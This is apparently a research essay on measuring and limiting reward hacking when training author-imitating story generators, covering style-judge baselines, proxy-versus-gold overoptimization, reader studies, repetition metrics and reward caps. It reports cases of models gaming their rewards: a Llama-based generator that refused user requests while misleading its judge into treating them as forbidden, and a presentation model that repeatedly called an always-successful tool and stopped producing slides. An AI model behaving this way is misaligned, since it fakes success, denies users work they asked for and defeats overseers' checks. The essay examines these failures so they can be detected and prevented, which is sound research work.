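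*Writing-Zero* is the third strongest of the four cases. Both models began from the same weights, and the difference in added explanation is large, but the algorithm also changed and there is no figure for the starting model, so the difference has too many possible causes. The wedding-party anecdote is the weakest case because it is second-hand and has no numbers, although it is the closest to what might go wrong in a story generator. The poetry study is not ranked because it did not compare the same model before and after training on a reward.

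## Checking whether a higher style score means better style

The Birmingham generators' high style scores come from the judge that trained them, so we can't tell from those scores whether a reader would find the stories closer to Austen or Hardy. The easiest check should come first, and it needs only the judge and the author's books. The next is to track a second score during training. Testing with readers should come last, because it is slow and expensive, and their answers are easier to interpret once the earlier checks have caught the obvious faults.

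### Scoring genuine passages

A style score of 0.984 is hard to interpret without knowing how Austen's own prose scores. A within-book baseline would compare passages of *Pride and Prejudice* with each other, leaving out neighbouring passages because they often share a scene. A cross-book baseline would compare them with passages from *Emma* and Austen's other novels. Neither needs new labels. *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* alone gave the first Birmingham version 89 passages, enough for 3,916 pairs.

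Liu and colleagues report neither baseline for their four authors, but their calibration uses genuine pairs from different books by many authors. Three quarters of those pairs score below 1, and the median is about 0.77, based on the appendix's figures for 1,500-word passages. All four generators average above this median, and the Austen stories average 0.984.

This is a warning sign, because an imitation should not usually resemble an author's book more than the author's other books do. It does not prove there is a problem, because the benchmark pairs come from different books, while each generator was trained and tested against passages from one book. Passages from one novel share a narrator, setting and vocabulary, so they probably resemble each other more than they resemble the author's other work. If passages of *Pride and Prejudice* average 0.98 against each other, the generator's score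 is unremarkable. If they average 0.85, the generated stories match the novel's passages more closely than those passages match each other, despite having different plots. The judge would then probably be rewarding an exaggerated version of Austen's style, or something other than style.

The cross-book baseline would show whether the generator has learned Austen's style or only the habits of one book. If the generated stories score much lower against *Emma* than against *Pride and Prejudice*, and the scores of genuine passages from *Pride and Prejudice* drop far less, the generator has probably learned features of that one novel.

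Both baselines should be repeated with the names of people and places replaced. In the revised version, the content grader's instructions cap the mark of any story that contains the author's name or the book's title but have no rule about characters, so a story could mention Mr Darcy without losing any content marks. If replacing names lowers the generated stories' scores more than those of genuine cross-book pairs, the names accounted for part of the reward.

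As a different check, Liu and colleagues kept *Pride and Prejudice* and *Tess of the d'Urbervilles* out of the judge's training data. The judge therefore cannot have memorised them during fine-tuning, though it could still score old-fashioned vocabulary in general too highly.

The published scores also don't distinguish between stories at the top of the scale. With the appendix's figures, raw similarities of 0.82 and 0.95 both become a style score of 1. The Austen scores average 0.984, with a standard deviation of 0.030. If the scores would be normally distributed without the ceiling, these figures imply that a little over 60% of the stories had reached it. Because training used raw similarity, it could have kept pushing those stories closer to the reference passages without changing their published scores. A plot of the raw similarities next to those of genuine pairs would show how far the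 stories had moved.

### Proxy and gold scores during training

Genuine passages can show that a finished generator's score is suspicious, but not when the problem began. Finding when it began requires applying a better measure of quality to copies of the generator saved throughout training. Using people for this would be expensive, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a model instead.

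Gao and colleagues treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward. They used this model to label the better response in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels. They optimised a generator against each proxy and scored the generator's responses with both the proxy and the large model. Because the large model's scores defined what counted as good, the researchers could measure exactly where the proxy was wrong.

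As optimisation continued, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed this curve:

gold reward = d × (a − b × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the generator and its starting point, and the gold reward is the gain since training began. The constant a sets how quickly the gold reward improves at first, and b sets how strongly the proxy's errors pull it down. The gold reward peaks at log d = a/b − 1 and falls back to zero at log d = a/b, where d is about 2.7 times its value at the peak and the divergence is about 7.4 times as large.

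For example, if a is 1 and b is 0.4, the gold reward peaks with a gain of about 1.8 at a divergence of 20, and the gain falls back to zero at a divergence of 148. Gao and colleagues caution that the formula probably fails very near zero divergence, where its slope becomes infinite.

They also tested best-of-n sampling, in which the generator writes n responses and the proxy picks the best, leaving the generator's weights unchanged. The gold reward then followed d × (a − b × d). They chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it still fit when they later raised n to 60,000.

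Larger proxies had smaller values of b, so the gold score peaked higher and later. Training the proxy on more data also helped. A larger generator gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues point out that this last result may depend on the training settings.

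The fall in the gold score also suggests that the proxy's errors are systematic. If the proxy score were the gold score plus well-behaved random noise, the gold score would keep rising with it, only more slowly. With noise as variable as the gold score, the gold score would rise by half a point on average for each extra point of proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to responses unlike those the proxy had learned from.

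The same design would work for style. A large judge trained on authorship pairs could label data for a small judge, which could then supply the reward. The large judge's scores would show how much training the small judge could support before the two judges' scores diverged. But if the large judge scored topic instead of style, the small one would learn to do the same, and both scores could rise without any improvement in style. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out the gap between the gold model's labels and what people want. They also expected that their curves might not hold for generators capable of actively manipulating the reward model.

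### When a second judge makes the same mistakes

A style project can use a held-out judge as a rough substitute for the gold reward, as *AuthorMix* did for its rewrites. If the held-out score falls while the training judge's score rises, the generator has probably exploited the training judge. If both scores rise, the writing may have improved, or the two judges may share an error.

Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale (a different group from Liu and colleagues in the Birmingham study) encountered this second problem in March 2026. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* adapted Gao and colleagues' design to judges that are language models. The gold-standard judge, gpt-oss-120b, marked responses from 0 to 9. The group then trained smaller Qwen3 models on about 164,000 examples to give the same marks.

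Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately. The reasoning judges first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned to do from the gold-standard judge's reasoning. Each judge then supplied the reward for training three small language models with GRPO on general requests.

The results with the non-reasoning judges resembled those of Gao and colleagues. Most generators eventually received the top score of 9 from the judge used to train them, while their gold-standard scores rose and then fell. Using a larger judge delayed the fall, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent it, and neither did a KL penalty.

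With the reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, both scores rose. The gold-standard score improved slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Someone looking only at these two scores would conclude that the training had succeeded.

Researchers who read the outputs of a generator trained from Llama 3.1 8B found that it had learned to refuse the user's request and mislead the judge into treating the request as forbidden. It did this consistently in the 100 or so examples they inspected. They repeatedly rewrote the gold-standard judge's instructions to make it detect the strategy, without success.

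The same strategy worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's responses with those of a baseline model. The Llama generator scored 89.6% on the creative-writing subset, between OpenAI's o3 (92.4%) and DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%). Liu, Yu and colleagues attribute that score to outputs that deceive the judge, and warn against relying on one judge or one benchmark. The generators trained from the other two starting models scored lower, so the result may depend on the starting model.

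How well a judge agreed with the gold-standard judge on ordinary responses was a poor guide to what happened in training:

| Training judge | Agreement with the gold-standard judge (Krippendorff's α × 100) | Gold-standard score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with marking guides | 89.7 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | Rose |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | Rose |
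| 8B, reasoning, not trained on the gold-standard judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Fell |

The 14-billion-parameter judge with marking guides had the best agreement, but its generator still lost gold-standard score. The last two rows suggest that the other scores rose because judges that learned from the gold-standard judge's reasoning may also have picked up its weaknesses, so a generator that learned to fool one could fool both. If so, the gold-standard judge was not an independent check on the reasoning judges.

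GPT-4.1's judgments are better evidence that separate judges can share an error, because GPT-4.1 had not labelled any of the training data and it compared pairs of responses instead of marking them one at a time. But GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so they may share weaknesses. Gemini 2.5, which the benchmark also supports as a judge, would have made a stronger test.

The exact strategy is unlikely to work on a style judge, because an embedding model does not follow instructions or evaluate claims about a text. The prompted content grader in the Birmingham reward is more vulnerable to it. But two style judges can share other errors. The Birmingham group fine-tuned four embedding models on the same graded pairs and chose one. Any of the other three would be a convenient second judge, but they could all have learned the same shortcuts.

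A second judge should use different evidence. One candidate is Burrows' Delta, a 2002 method that compares how often texts use common words. The Birmingham group rejected methods of this kind as a reward, arguing that they are less reliable for long stories and easily confused by topic. Those are reasonable objections to training on one, but a held-out check does not need to provide a smooth reward. Counts of "the", "of" and "but" also depend less on a story's topic than a full embedding does.

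A second judge is worth testing for the first one's faults before it is used. The test changes one feature of genuine passages at a time, such as the names, dialect spellings or punctuation. If new names alone lower both judges' scores by a similar amount, the second judge cannot be trusted to catch a generator that exploits names.

### Asking readers

Careful readers are the closest available thing to the gold reward, and automated judges of story quality are not yet a good replacement for them. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) tested such judges on 2,480 pairs of stories posted on Reddit in response to writing prompts, and counted the story with more upvotes as the better one. To limit other influences, it used only pairs with a clear gap in votes and a winner that was posted later, and it balanced the lengths of winners and losers.

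| Judge | Agreement with Reddit's preference |
|---|---|
| Small open-weight models, prompted (Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B) | 58–60% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best prompted model | 73% |
| Judge trained on 43,827 other pairs, reasoning before its verdict | 72% |
| Judge trained on the same pairs, without reasoning | 78% |

Random guessing would score 50%. The prompted models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. Upvotes are an imperfect measure of quality because they can depend on humour, timing or the author's reputation.

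The trained judge was much less useful on machine-written stories. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o generate 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then took the stories the judge scored highest and lowest in each set. Between 10 and 13 crowd workers compared each pair and chose the higher-scoring story 56.4% of the time. This is a small advantage for stories from opposite ends of a ranking of 64. The 2025 preprint of *LitBench* gives a similar split, 57% to 41%, and reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on these stories.

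The judge also did poorly on five benchmarks of edited drafts, which consist largely of machine-written text. It scored between 47% and 54% on four and 67% on the fifth. A judge trained on human stories can therefore fail on the kind of text a generator produces, and a style judge trained on novels could fail in the same way.

A human test of the Birmingham method should compare stories that the reference model and the finished generator wrote for the same new plots. Readers should not know which model wrote which story, and half should see each pair in the opposite order. Similarly, *EnGRICH* (2026) shows automated judges every LitBench pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the first or second position.

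The test should also assess style, quality and sameness separately. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) describes WritingPreferenceBench, a useful example of how to do part of this. Eleven professional evaluators spent eight hours learning a common marking scheme, then gave each response separate marks for creativity, style and emotional resonance. The responses were anonymous and of similar length. But the benchmark does not measure whether a text resembles a particular author's writing, or whether a model's outputs resemble each other.

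To check style, readers could see a real passage by the author, ideally from a book not used in training, and choose which of two stories is closer to it in style. Some pairs should instead contain one passage by Austen and one by another novelist of her period. If readers cannot pick out Austen, their choices between generated stories are weak evidence about the judge. This control matters because raters in the *AuthorMix* study barely agreed about style. People who know the author's work well would probably be more consistent.

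To judge quality, a different group of readers should see the same stories without the passage or the author's name, and choose the one they would rather read. Using separate groups prevents readers from rating a story as more like Austen just because they enjoyed it.

Checking for repetition needs a different format, because a reader who sees one story from each model can't tell whether either model repeats itself. Readers could instead compare ten stories from each model, written for the same ten plots, and decide which set is more repetitive. The twenty stories would total about 30,000 words, so most readers could read only the openings, while a smaller group reads the stories in full.

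The number of comparisons a study needs depends on how strong the readers' preference is. If readers truly prefer the trained generator 60% of the time, about 200 independent comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting that preference at the usual 5% significance level. If they prefer it 55% of the time, it takes nearly 800. A study that reuses the same stories or readers will need more, since those answers are not independent.

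If readers find the trained generator's stories closer to Austen but less enjoyable, the style judge may be accurate and the weight on style too high. If they notice no improvement in style despite a large rise in the style score, the generator has probably exploited the judge. Readers might also prefer its stories for both style and quality but find that all ten begin much the same way.

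## Measuring repetition across stories

A loss of variety across stories can only be seen by comparing them, so a score for a single story cannot show it. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes mode collapse as a case where the reward rises, the KL divergence levels off and each output scores well, while the variety of the outputs disappears. The paper applies a general definition to this known problem and reports no experiment on mode collapse.

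Bajaj cites a simulation in Pandey's *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026) in which a system's outputs shrank from 20 categories to 3 while accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88. Pandey fixed the simulated accuracy in that range, so the example illustrates the problem but doesn't show that it happens in practice.

Bajaj also distinguishes failures that the available data can't reveal from failures that go unnoticed only because nobody measures them. Repeated openings are the second kind, because the Birmingham training run already produced 16 stories per prompt, and counting how many began alike would have taken almost no extra work.

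### Misleading training signals

Trainers usually watch the reward and the KL divergence, and sometimes the spread of the rewards. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam (2026), in *Learning to Present*, describe a run in which the reward and its spread both gave the wrong impression. They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to produce business presentations by calling software tools. After 200 steps it completed 46 of 48 test presentations, with an average quality of 0.724 out of 1. After 300 steps it completed none, and its quality score was 0. The training reward kept rising throughout:

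| Training steps | Average reward | Lowest and highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| 200–249 | −0.593 | −0.875 and −0.188 |
| 250–299 | −0.375 | −0.750 and −0.063 |
| 300–349 | −0.238 | −0.688 and 0.000 |
| 350–399 | −0.125 | −0.375 and 0.000 |

The model had learned to call a tool that reviews the slides made so far, because the tool always reported success and earned a small reward. By step 1,000, the model called it on all 35 turns and made no slides. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam at first attributed the high reward variance at step 300 to healthy variety in the model's behaviour, but after testing the model they concluded that it came from leftover habits of the original model. The gap between the lowest and highest rewards was about 0.69 in each of the first three rows, so it did not help predict the collapse.

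This failure was easier to detect than a repeated opening would be, because the late presentations were worthless and looking at any one of them would have shown it. The run had no KL penalty or reference model, so it provides no evidence about KL curves.

The variance of the rewards is also a poor guide to repetition across stories. Sixteen stories can share a first paragraph and still score very differently because of what follows it, while sixteen completely different stories can all score about 0.7.

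A smooth rise in KL divergence may be a sign of stable updates, as Liu and colleagues took it to be, but it is also compatible with severe narrowing. Settling on one of ten equally likely openings produces a divergence of 2.3, which is about 0.001 per token over a 2,000-token story and would be invisible on most plots. A curve that levels off is no more reassuring, since it would also level off once the generator had settled on one opening.

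Some trainers also log the entropy of the generator's next-token predictions, which is high when many words are plausible at each point. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes this token-level variety from variety in the finished outputs, and reports that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently. A generator that began every story with the same sentence could still have high average entropy if many words were plausible at each point in the next thousand.

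### Collecting the stories

A useful sample has many prompts and several stories for each. In slides on their study of reinforcement learning from human feedback, Kirk and Mediratta separate per-input diversity, measured over several outputs for one input, from cross-input diversity, measured over outputs for different inputs. A single figure for all the stories can hide the difference. Consider two generators that each write ten stories for each of 20 plots:

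| Generator | Matching openings, same plot | Matching openings, different plots | Matching openings, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has one fixed opening for each plot | 100% | 0% | 4.5% |
| Picks at random from 20 openings for every plot | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The last column makes the generators look alike, because 19,000 of the 19,900 story pairs come from different plots. But a user who asked the first generator for ten versions of one story would get the same opening ten times.

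Repetition across plots is worth measuring separately because a loss of variety on some prompts can spread to others. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found this in models that solve reasoning problems. After reinforcement learning, a model gave fewer different answers than before, even to questions it had not yet solved, where no correct answer had earned a reward. The paper's explanation is that concentrating on answers to the solved questions also reduced variety on the unsolved ones. Stories may not behave the same way, but the finding is a reason to test prompts not used in training.

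Because the Birmingham test prompts cover only ten plots, repetition between two stories for the same plot should count as repetition within a plot, even if their reference passages differ. When estimating uncertainty, one should resample whole plots rather than individual stories.

With 200 stories, an opening that the generator uses 5% of the time will almost certainly appear more than once, but one that it uses 1% of the time has only about a 60% chance. A sample of this size can detect severe narrowing but would miss many rarer patterns.

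The SFT model and several checkpoints from reinforcement learning should be given the same prompts and sampling settings, because changing the settings can move different measures of repetition in opposite directions. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (Shaib, Elazar and colleagues, 2024), raising OLMo-7B's sampling temperature from 0.8 to 0.95 in open-ended writing lowered one measure of grammatical repetition from 6.74 to 5.98, but slightly raised the share of texts containing a common grammatical pattern, from 71.8% to 75.4%.

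The author's own chapter openings provide a second baseline. If Hardy begins a tenth of his chapters with a time of day, a generator that does so in a tenth of its stories is probably imitating him. The comparison is rough, because a chapter in the middle of a novel can begin with characters the reader already knows, while a story has to introduce them. *Pride and Prejudice* has only 61 chapters, and the number of different openings depends heavily on sample size, so it's better to compare the chance that two randomly chosen openings match.

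Researchers should remove titles, notes and formatting before counting anything. Matthews and Hamilton had to remove titles from 28.6% of their machine-written poems, and from about three quarters of those by Ministral models. Otherwise, a common title would have counted as a common first line.

### The effective number of openings

Take 200 stories, of which 100 share one opening, 50 share another, and 50 each have an opening of their own. The chance that two random draws have the same opening is

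0.5² + 0.25² + 50 × (1/200)² ≈ 0.31

If a generator used N openings equally often, the chance that two of its stories shared an opening would be 1/N. Dividing 1 by 0.31 gives an effective number of about 3.2, so two stories from this set are as likely to match as if it had 3.2 equally common openings. The set has 52 different openings, but most readers would see only two of them often.

This measure gives little weight to rare openings. If the last 50 stories all shared a third opening instead of each having its own, the effective number would fall only to 2.7. A version based on entropy is more sensitive to such a change:

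effective number = e^(−Σ p log p)

Here p is the share of stories with each opening. The two versions answer different questions, so a careful study would report both:

| Measure | Last 50 stories all different | Last 50 stories share an opening |
|---|---|---|
| Different openings | 52 | 3 |
| Share with the most common opening | 50% | 50% |
| Effective number from the chance of a match | 3.2 | 2.7 |
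| Effective number from entropy | 7.5 | 2.8 |

Pandey's simulation shows how an entropy measure can understate a loss of variety. Normalised entropy, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.965 to 0.867 as the outputs shrank from 20 categories to 3. The figures suggest that Pandey divided the entropy by the maximum for the categories still in use. With that method, a system that uses three categories fairly evenly scores nearly as well as one that uses all 20. Dividing by the maximum for the original 20 categories would have given about 0.32 instead of 0.867.

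All these figures depend on what counts as the same opening. The simplest rule is to treat two openings as the same if their first few words match exactly. Matching on three words will group many unrelated stories under "It was a", while matching on twelve will separate openings that differ only in a character's name. Replacing names with a placeholder and reporting the results for three, six and twelve words would show how much the choice matters.

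### Wording, grammar and meaning

Matching first words cannot detect a reworded opening or a phrase that recurs later in the stories. Other measures cover some of these cases:

| Measure | What it computes | What it detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams | Different sequences of n words, divided by all sequences of n words | Reused phrases | Reworded openings and shared plots |
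| Self-BLEU | Overlap between each story's word sequences and those of the other stories | Stories with a lot of wording in common | A short shared opening in a long story |
| Compression ratio | Size of the text divided by its size after compression | Repeated strings of any length | Reworded openings and repeats that are far apart |
| Part-of-speech templates | Frequency of recurring sequences of grammatical tags | The same sentence pattern with different words | The same event in different grammar |
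| Nearest-neighbour similarity | Similarity between each opening's embedding and the closest other one | Reworded openings | How many stories share the pattern |
| Vendi score | An effective number based on the similarity of every pair | Loss of variety across the whole set | Which pattern is recurring |

"The river was low" and "the river was high" contain six two-word sequences, four of them different, so their share of distinct two-word sequences is 0.67. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) adds up these shares for sequences of one to four words, giving a maximum of 4. Full news articles scored 2.64, while the first three sentences of the same articles scored 3.04. The same journalists wrote both, so the gap probably reflects length. A longer text has more chances to reuse a phrase, so a generator could appear to have become more repetitive when its stories had only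 become longer. Comparing equal numbers of stories, cut to the same length, removes most of this problem.

The paper also found that the compression ratio correlates strongly with most other measures of repeated wording, so reporting all of them adds little. It recommends combining the ratio with Self-BLEU and a count of long phrases that recur across texts.

To detect repeated openings, these measures work better on the first 50 words of each story than on whole stories, where a shared first sentence would barely change the Self-BLEU score. The common compression program gzip also finds repeats only within the previous 32 kilobytes of text, which is about four stories of 1,500 words. It therefore cannot match identical openings in stories that are ten stories apart in the file.

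Part-of-speech templates detect repetition that word counts miss. Shaib and colleagues labelled each word with its part of speech and looked for the most frequent sequences of four to eight labels. "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" share only the word "a", but have the same sequence of article, adjective, noun, preposition, article, adjective and noun.

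Nearly every 1,500-word story is likely to contain at least one common template, since about 97% of OLMo-7B's much shorter summaries of film reviews did. The number of templates per word is therefore more informative than the share of stories with at least one.

Shaib and colleagues found that about three quarters of the templates in the models' texts also appeared in pre-training data, and that OLMo had learned its templates by the first checkpoint they examined. If a template is common in a generator's stories, that is therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning put it there, unless the template has become more common since SFT.

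An increase in a template's frequency may be a success, because an author's style consists partly of favourite sentence patterns. If Austen uses a template twice as often as the SFT model does, a good imitation should also use it more often than the SFT model. The increase is worrying when the template becomes more frequent than it is in Austen's prose, or when it is rare in her books.

Embeddings can detect openings that share a meaning but few words. However, averaging the similarity of all pairs can hide repetition. In *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, the average BERTScore similarity between a model's news summaries ranged only from 0.667 to 0.702 across six models, and it did not separate the models from human writers.

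Comparing each opening with its nearest neighbour is more sensitive, but can overstate repetition. If 200 stories consist of 100 pairs, each sharing an opening, every nearest neighbour has a similarity of 1, even though the set contains 100 different openings. Nearest-neighbour similarity also tends to rise as the sample grows, because each opening has more possible neighbours.

The Vendi score uses the whole table of pairwise similarities. It replaces the shares p in the entropy formula above with the eigenvalues of that table, each divided by the number of stories. If identical openings have a similarity of 1 and all others 0, these values are the shares, so the Vendi score of the example is 7.5. If the two common openings are close paraphrases with a similarity of 0.8, the score falls to about 5.8, whereas a count of exact matches would not change.

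Real embedding models rarely give unrelated texts a similarity of 0. The four models that Liu and colleagues tested before fine-tuning all gave passages by different authors an average similarity above 0.6. If every pair among 200 unrelated openings had a similarity of 0.7, the Vendi score would be about 9 instead of 200. The score is therefore useful mainly for comparing a generator with its SFT model, using the same embedding model and the same number of stories. The style judge is a poor embedding model for this comparison because it should give all successful imitations of Austen similar vectors.

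No single measure of repetition is enough, because different measures can rank models differently. In Matthews and Hamilton's study, the poems of two small Qwen3 models had the most words in common, more than those of the Ministral models that began a sixth of their poems with the same three words. Readers can also judge whether a set of stories feels repetitive, but they tend to confuse variety with quality, and they cannot read hundreds of stories at every checkpoint.

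### The substitution test

These measures can show that an opening has become more common, but not why. A substitution test checks whether the judge gives that opening a higher score. The researcher replaces the suspected opening with others of similar length, then puts the suspected opening into stories that began differently. The rest of each story stays the same, apart from any changes needed to keep names and tenses consistent. The judge scores both versions of each story against the same reference passage, and the average difference is the opening's direct effect on the score.

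This gives stronger evidence than comparing separate outputs with and without a pattern, as OpenAI did with creature words, because those outputs also differ in other ways. Pandey uses a similar check on explanations of a simulated risk model. In one explanation, geography ranked as the most important factor because it was correlated with the real cause. Removing geography changed the prediction by only 0.036, while removing transaction speed changed it by 0.451.

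Any edit might change the score, so the test needs a control that replaces one ordinary opening with another. The test should also use the judge's raw similarity, because a better opening cannot raise a style score that is already at its maximum of 1.

A clear gain means the judge scores stories higher for having the opening, so training would tend to make it more common. The higher score may still be justified if the sentence is more like Austen than the alternatives. Scoring the same pairs with a held-out judge would help to show whether it is justified or an error.

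If there is no gain, the repetition more likely comes from the SFT data or the training process. But a small test could easily miss a gain of 0.002 in raw similarity, which is enough to offset the revised Birmingham version's KL penalty for using a single opening. If the effect of a swap varied between stories with a standard deviation of 0.02, a test with 200 stories would have a standard error of 0.0014, and reliably detecting a gain of 0.002 would take about 800 stories. The content grader should also score the same stories, because it might be rewarding the opening instead.

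The test also misses any effect the opening has on the rest of the story. To detect this, researchers can have the generator write new stories from the suspected opening and from several alternatives, using the same plots, and have the judge score the complete stories. However, a generator trained on thousands of stories with one opening may have become better at continuing from it. Researchers could have the SFT model write continuations too, to see whether the opening already had an advantage when reinforcement learning began.

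## Limiting how far the judge is exploited

When tests show that a style judge scores something too highly, trainers can improve the judge or limit how hard they optimise the generator for the judge's score. Limiting optimisation is simpler because the judge can stay as it is.

### Stopping early and KL budgets

Early stopping means saving copies of the generator during training and keeping the one that scores highest on a better measure of quality than the judge, such as readers' choices. A KL budget limits how far the generator can diverge from the reference model. The two have similar effects, as Gao and colleagues found when they compared a KL penalty with early stopping.

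A result in *Rubric Curriculum RL* suggests when to stop training. If a judge picks the better of two outputs, the expected gain in quality is the average difference in quality between the outputs multiplied by the judge's skill. Skill is the probability that the judge picks the better output, weighted by the size of the difference, minus one half. If pairs of stories differ by 0.2 on average and the judge picks the better one 75% of the time, whatever the size of the difference, the gain is 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.05. When skill falls to zero, the judge's choices no longer improve the stories, and below zero they make them worse. A trainer could therefore ask readers to compare pairs of stories from the latest checkpoint, and stop training when the judge agrees with them no more often than chance.

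The right size for a KL budget depends on how much data the judge learned from. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived this limit:

gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

- The gain is the rise in average gold reward above the starting model's.
- σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward across possible responses.
- K is the divergence budget in nats, the unit of divergence when logarithms are natural.
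- M is the number of comparisons behind the judge, each recording which of two responses is better.
- p is the share of all possible responses that could answer a given prompt. It represents how far comparisons made for one prompt help with another.

A small budget limits how far the generator can move towards good responses, and a budget of K nats allows a gain of at most σ√(2K). The judge also cannot identify good responses if it has too little data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, so the generator can do no better than the best of those. The formula contains a logarithm because the expected maximum of many draws from a normal distribution grows very slowly with the number of draws.

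For M = 100,000 comparisons and p = 1, the data term is log(200,001), or about 12.2 nats, and the gain cannot exceed 4.9σ. A larger budget would not raise that limit, but it would let the generator exploit the judge's errors further. A million comparisons would raise the data term to 14.5 nats but the limit by only 9%, to 5.4σ. If p were 0.01, the data term for 100,000 comparisons would be 7.6 nats.

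Aouad and colleagues also prove that a suitable judge can achieve a gain of the same order, but with log(p√(2M)) as the data term. This term is 6.1 nats for the same 100,000 comparisons, so even in this idealised setting the theory gives only a range for the budget.

Their experiment used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard. It labelled 300,000 pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, and proxy models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters learned from between 600 and 300,000 of these pairs. Each proxy chose the best of up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The researchers recorded each proxy's highest gold reward as the number of responses varied.

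For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 99.0% for one based on log M, which fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy. The two curves are hard to tell apart because log M only doubles between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, though √log M fitted significantly better for the two larger proxies with noise-free labels. Curves proportional to M or √M fitted much worse.

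The experiment is better evidence for the slow growth with data than for any particular budget. It selected or reweighted fixed samples, without reinforcement learning. Its strongest selection had a divergence of only about 8 nats, so it did not test a budget of 12.

The figure of 12 nats does not apply to the Birmingham judge, although Liu and colleagues also trained it on about 100,000 pairs. Each comparison in the theorem ranks two possible responses. The label on a Birmingham pair measures how similar two passages are and does not rank stories. Neither passage is a story that the generator wrote. For example, two passages by different authors, each with half its sentences replaced, get a label of 0.3.

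The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different responses are independent, so a judge's training pairs give it no information about other responses. Taken literally, this assumption would mean the Birmingham judge could not improve the generator at all. Real judges generalise to new text, but the number of training pairs does not show how well.

The length of a story also creates a problem, because a new style changes word choices from beginning to end. If the change added 0.05 nats of divergence per token, an illustrative figure, the total for a 2,000-token story would be 100 nats. A limit of 12.2 nats could therefore block much of the intended change in style and still allow severe repetition, because reusing one opening adds little divergence.

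### Capping the style reward

With a cap on similarity, text earns no extra style reward for scoring higher than genuine text does. The style part of the reward becomes min(s, c), where s is the raw similarity and c is the cap. A reasonable cap for the revised Birmingham judge would be 0.66. Based on the appendix's figures, that is roughly the average similarity between two 1,500-word passages from different books by the same author.

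The table applies this cap to four finished stories, using the Birmingham weights:

| Story | Raw similarity | Content mark (out of 9) | Reward without cap | Reward with cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 5 | 0.807 | 0.663 |
| B | 0.80 | 6 | 0.780 | 0.696 |
| C | 0.70 | 7 | 0.753 | 0.729 |
| D | 0.50 | 7 | 0.633 | 0.633 |

Without the cap, A ranks first despite having the lowest content mark. The cap gives A, B and C the same style reward, so their ranking depends on their content marks and C comes first. A's total reward is now below the group average of 0.680, so the update makes A less likely. D's style score is below the cap, so D gets a lower total reward than C despite having the same content mark. Training therefore still rewards the generator for improving a weak imitation.

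Nobody seems to have tested a fixed ceiling on a style judge's reward. The closest evidence is in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), in which Fu, Zhao and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO on general requests. The unmodified reward kept rising while another language model, DeepSeek-V3, preferred the outputs less and less often. A fixed ceiling on the reward reduced this problem, as did a KL coefficient ten times larger.

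The group also compared other ways of changing the reward. The table shows how often DeepSeek-V3 preferred each trained model to the SFT model on a public benchmark, after correcting for length:

| Reward | Win rate against the SFT model |
|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.1% |
| Limited to within one standard deviation of a running mean | 0.0% |
| From one reward model made by averaging the weights of several (WARM) | 60.7% |
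| Rescaled between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of the reward minus a reference response's reward (PAR) | 70.8% |

Limiting rewards around a running mean failed completely, probably because the mean rises with the generator's scores and so raises the cap. A cap based on genuine text would stay fixed.

PAR's sigmoid resembles the one in the first Birmingham version, but it is steepest at the score of a reference response, which is about where training starts. The Birmingham sigmoid was steepest halfway between the different-author and same-author averages. When Fu and colleagues tried a curve that was nearly flat at the start, the model improved more slowly at first and reward hacking appeared later. The Birmingham curve could have had the same weakness if the generator's first stories scored close to the different-author average.

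These results probably overstate what a cap would do in GRPO. Fu and colleagues attribute much of PAR's benefit to keeping rewards small enough for PPO's second network, which learns poorly from very large ones. GRPO has no such network, and PAR helped less with GRPO. Raw similarity also cannot exceed 1, so the Birmingham reward never becomes very large.

A cap also does not correct the judge's errors below it. If familiar names raise a story's similarity from 0.50 to 0.66, the generator still receives the whole bonus. Once most stories are above the cap, training depends mainly on the content grader, which the generator could learn to exploit instead. But when the style reward levels off, that would at least be a useful signal to consider stopping, much as Fu and colleagues used the plateau in their own reward.

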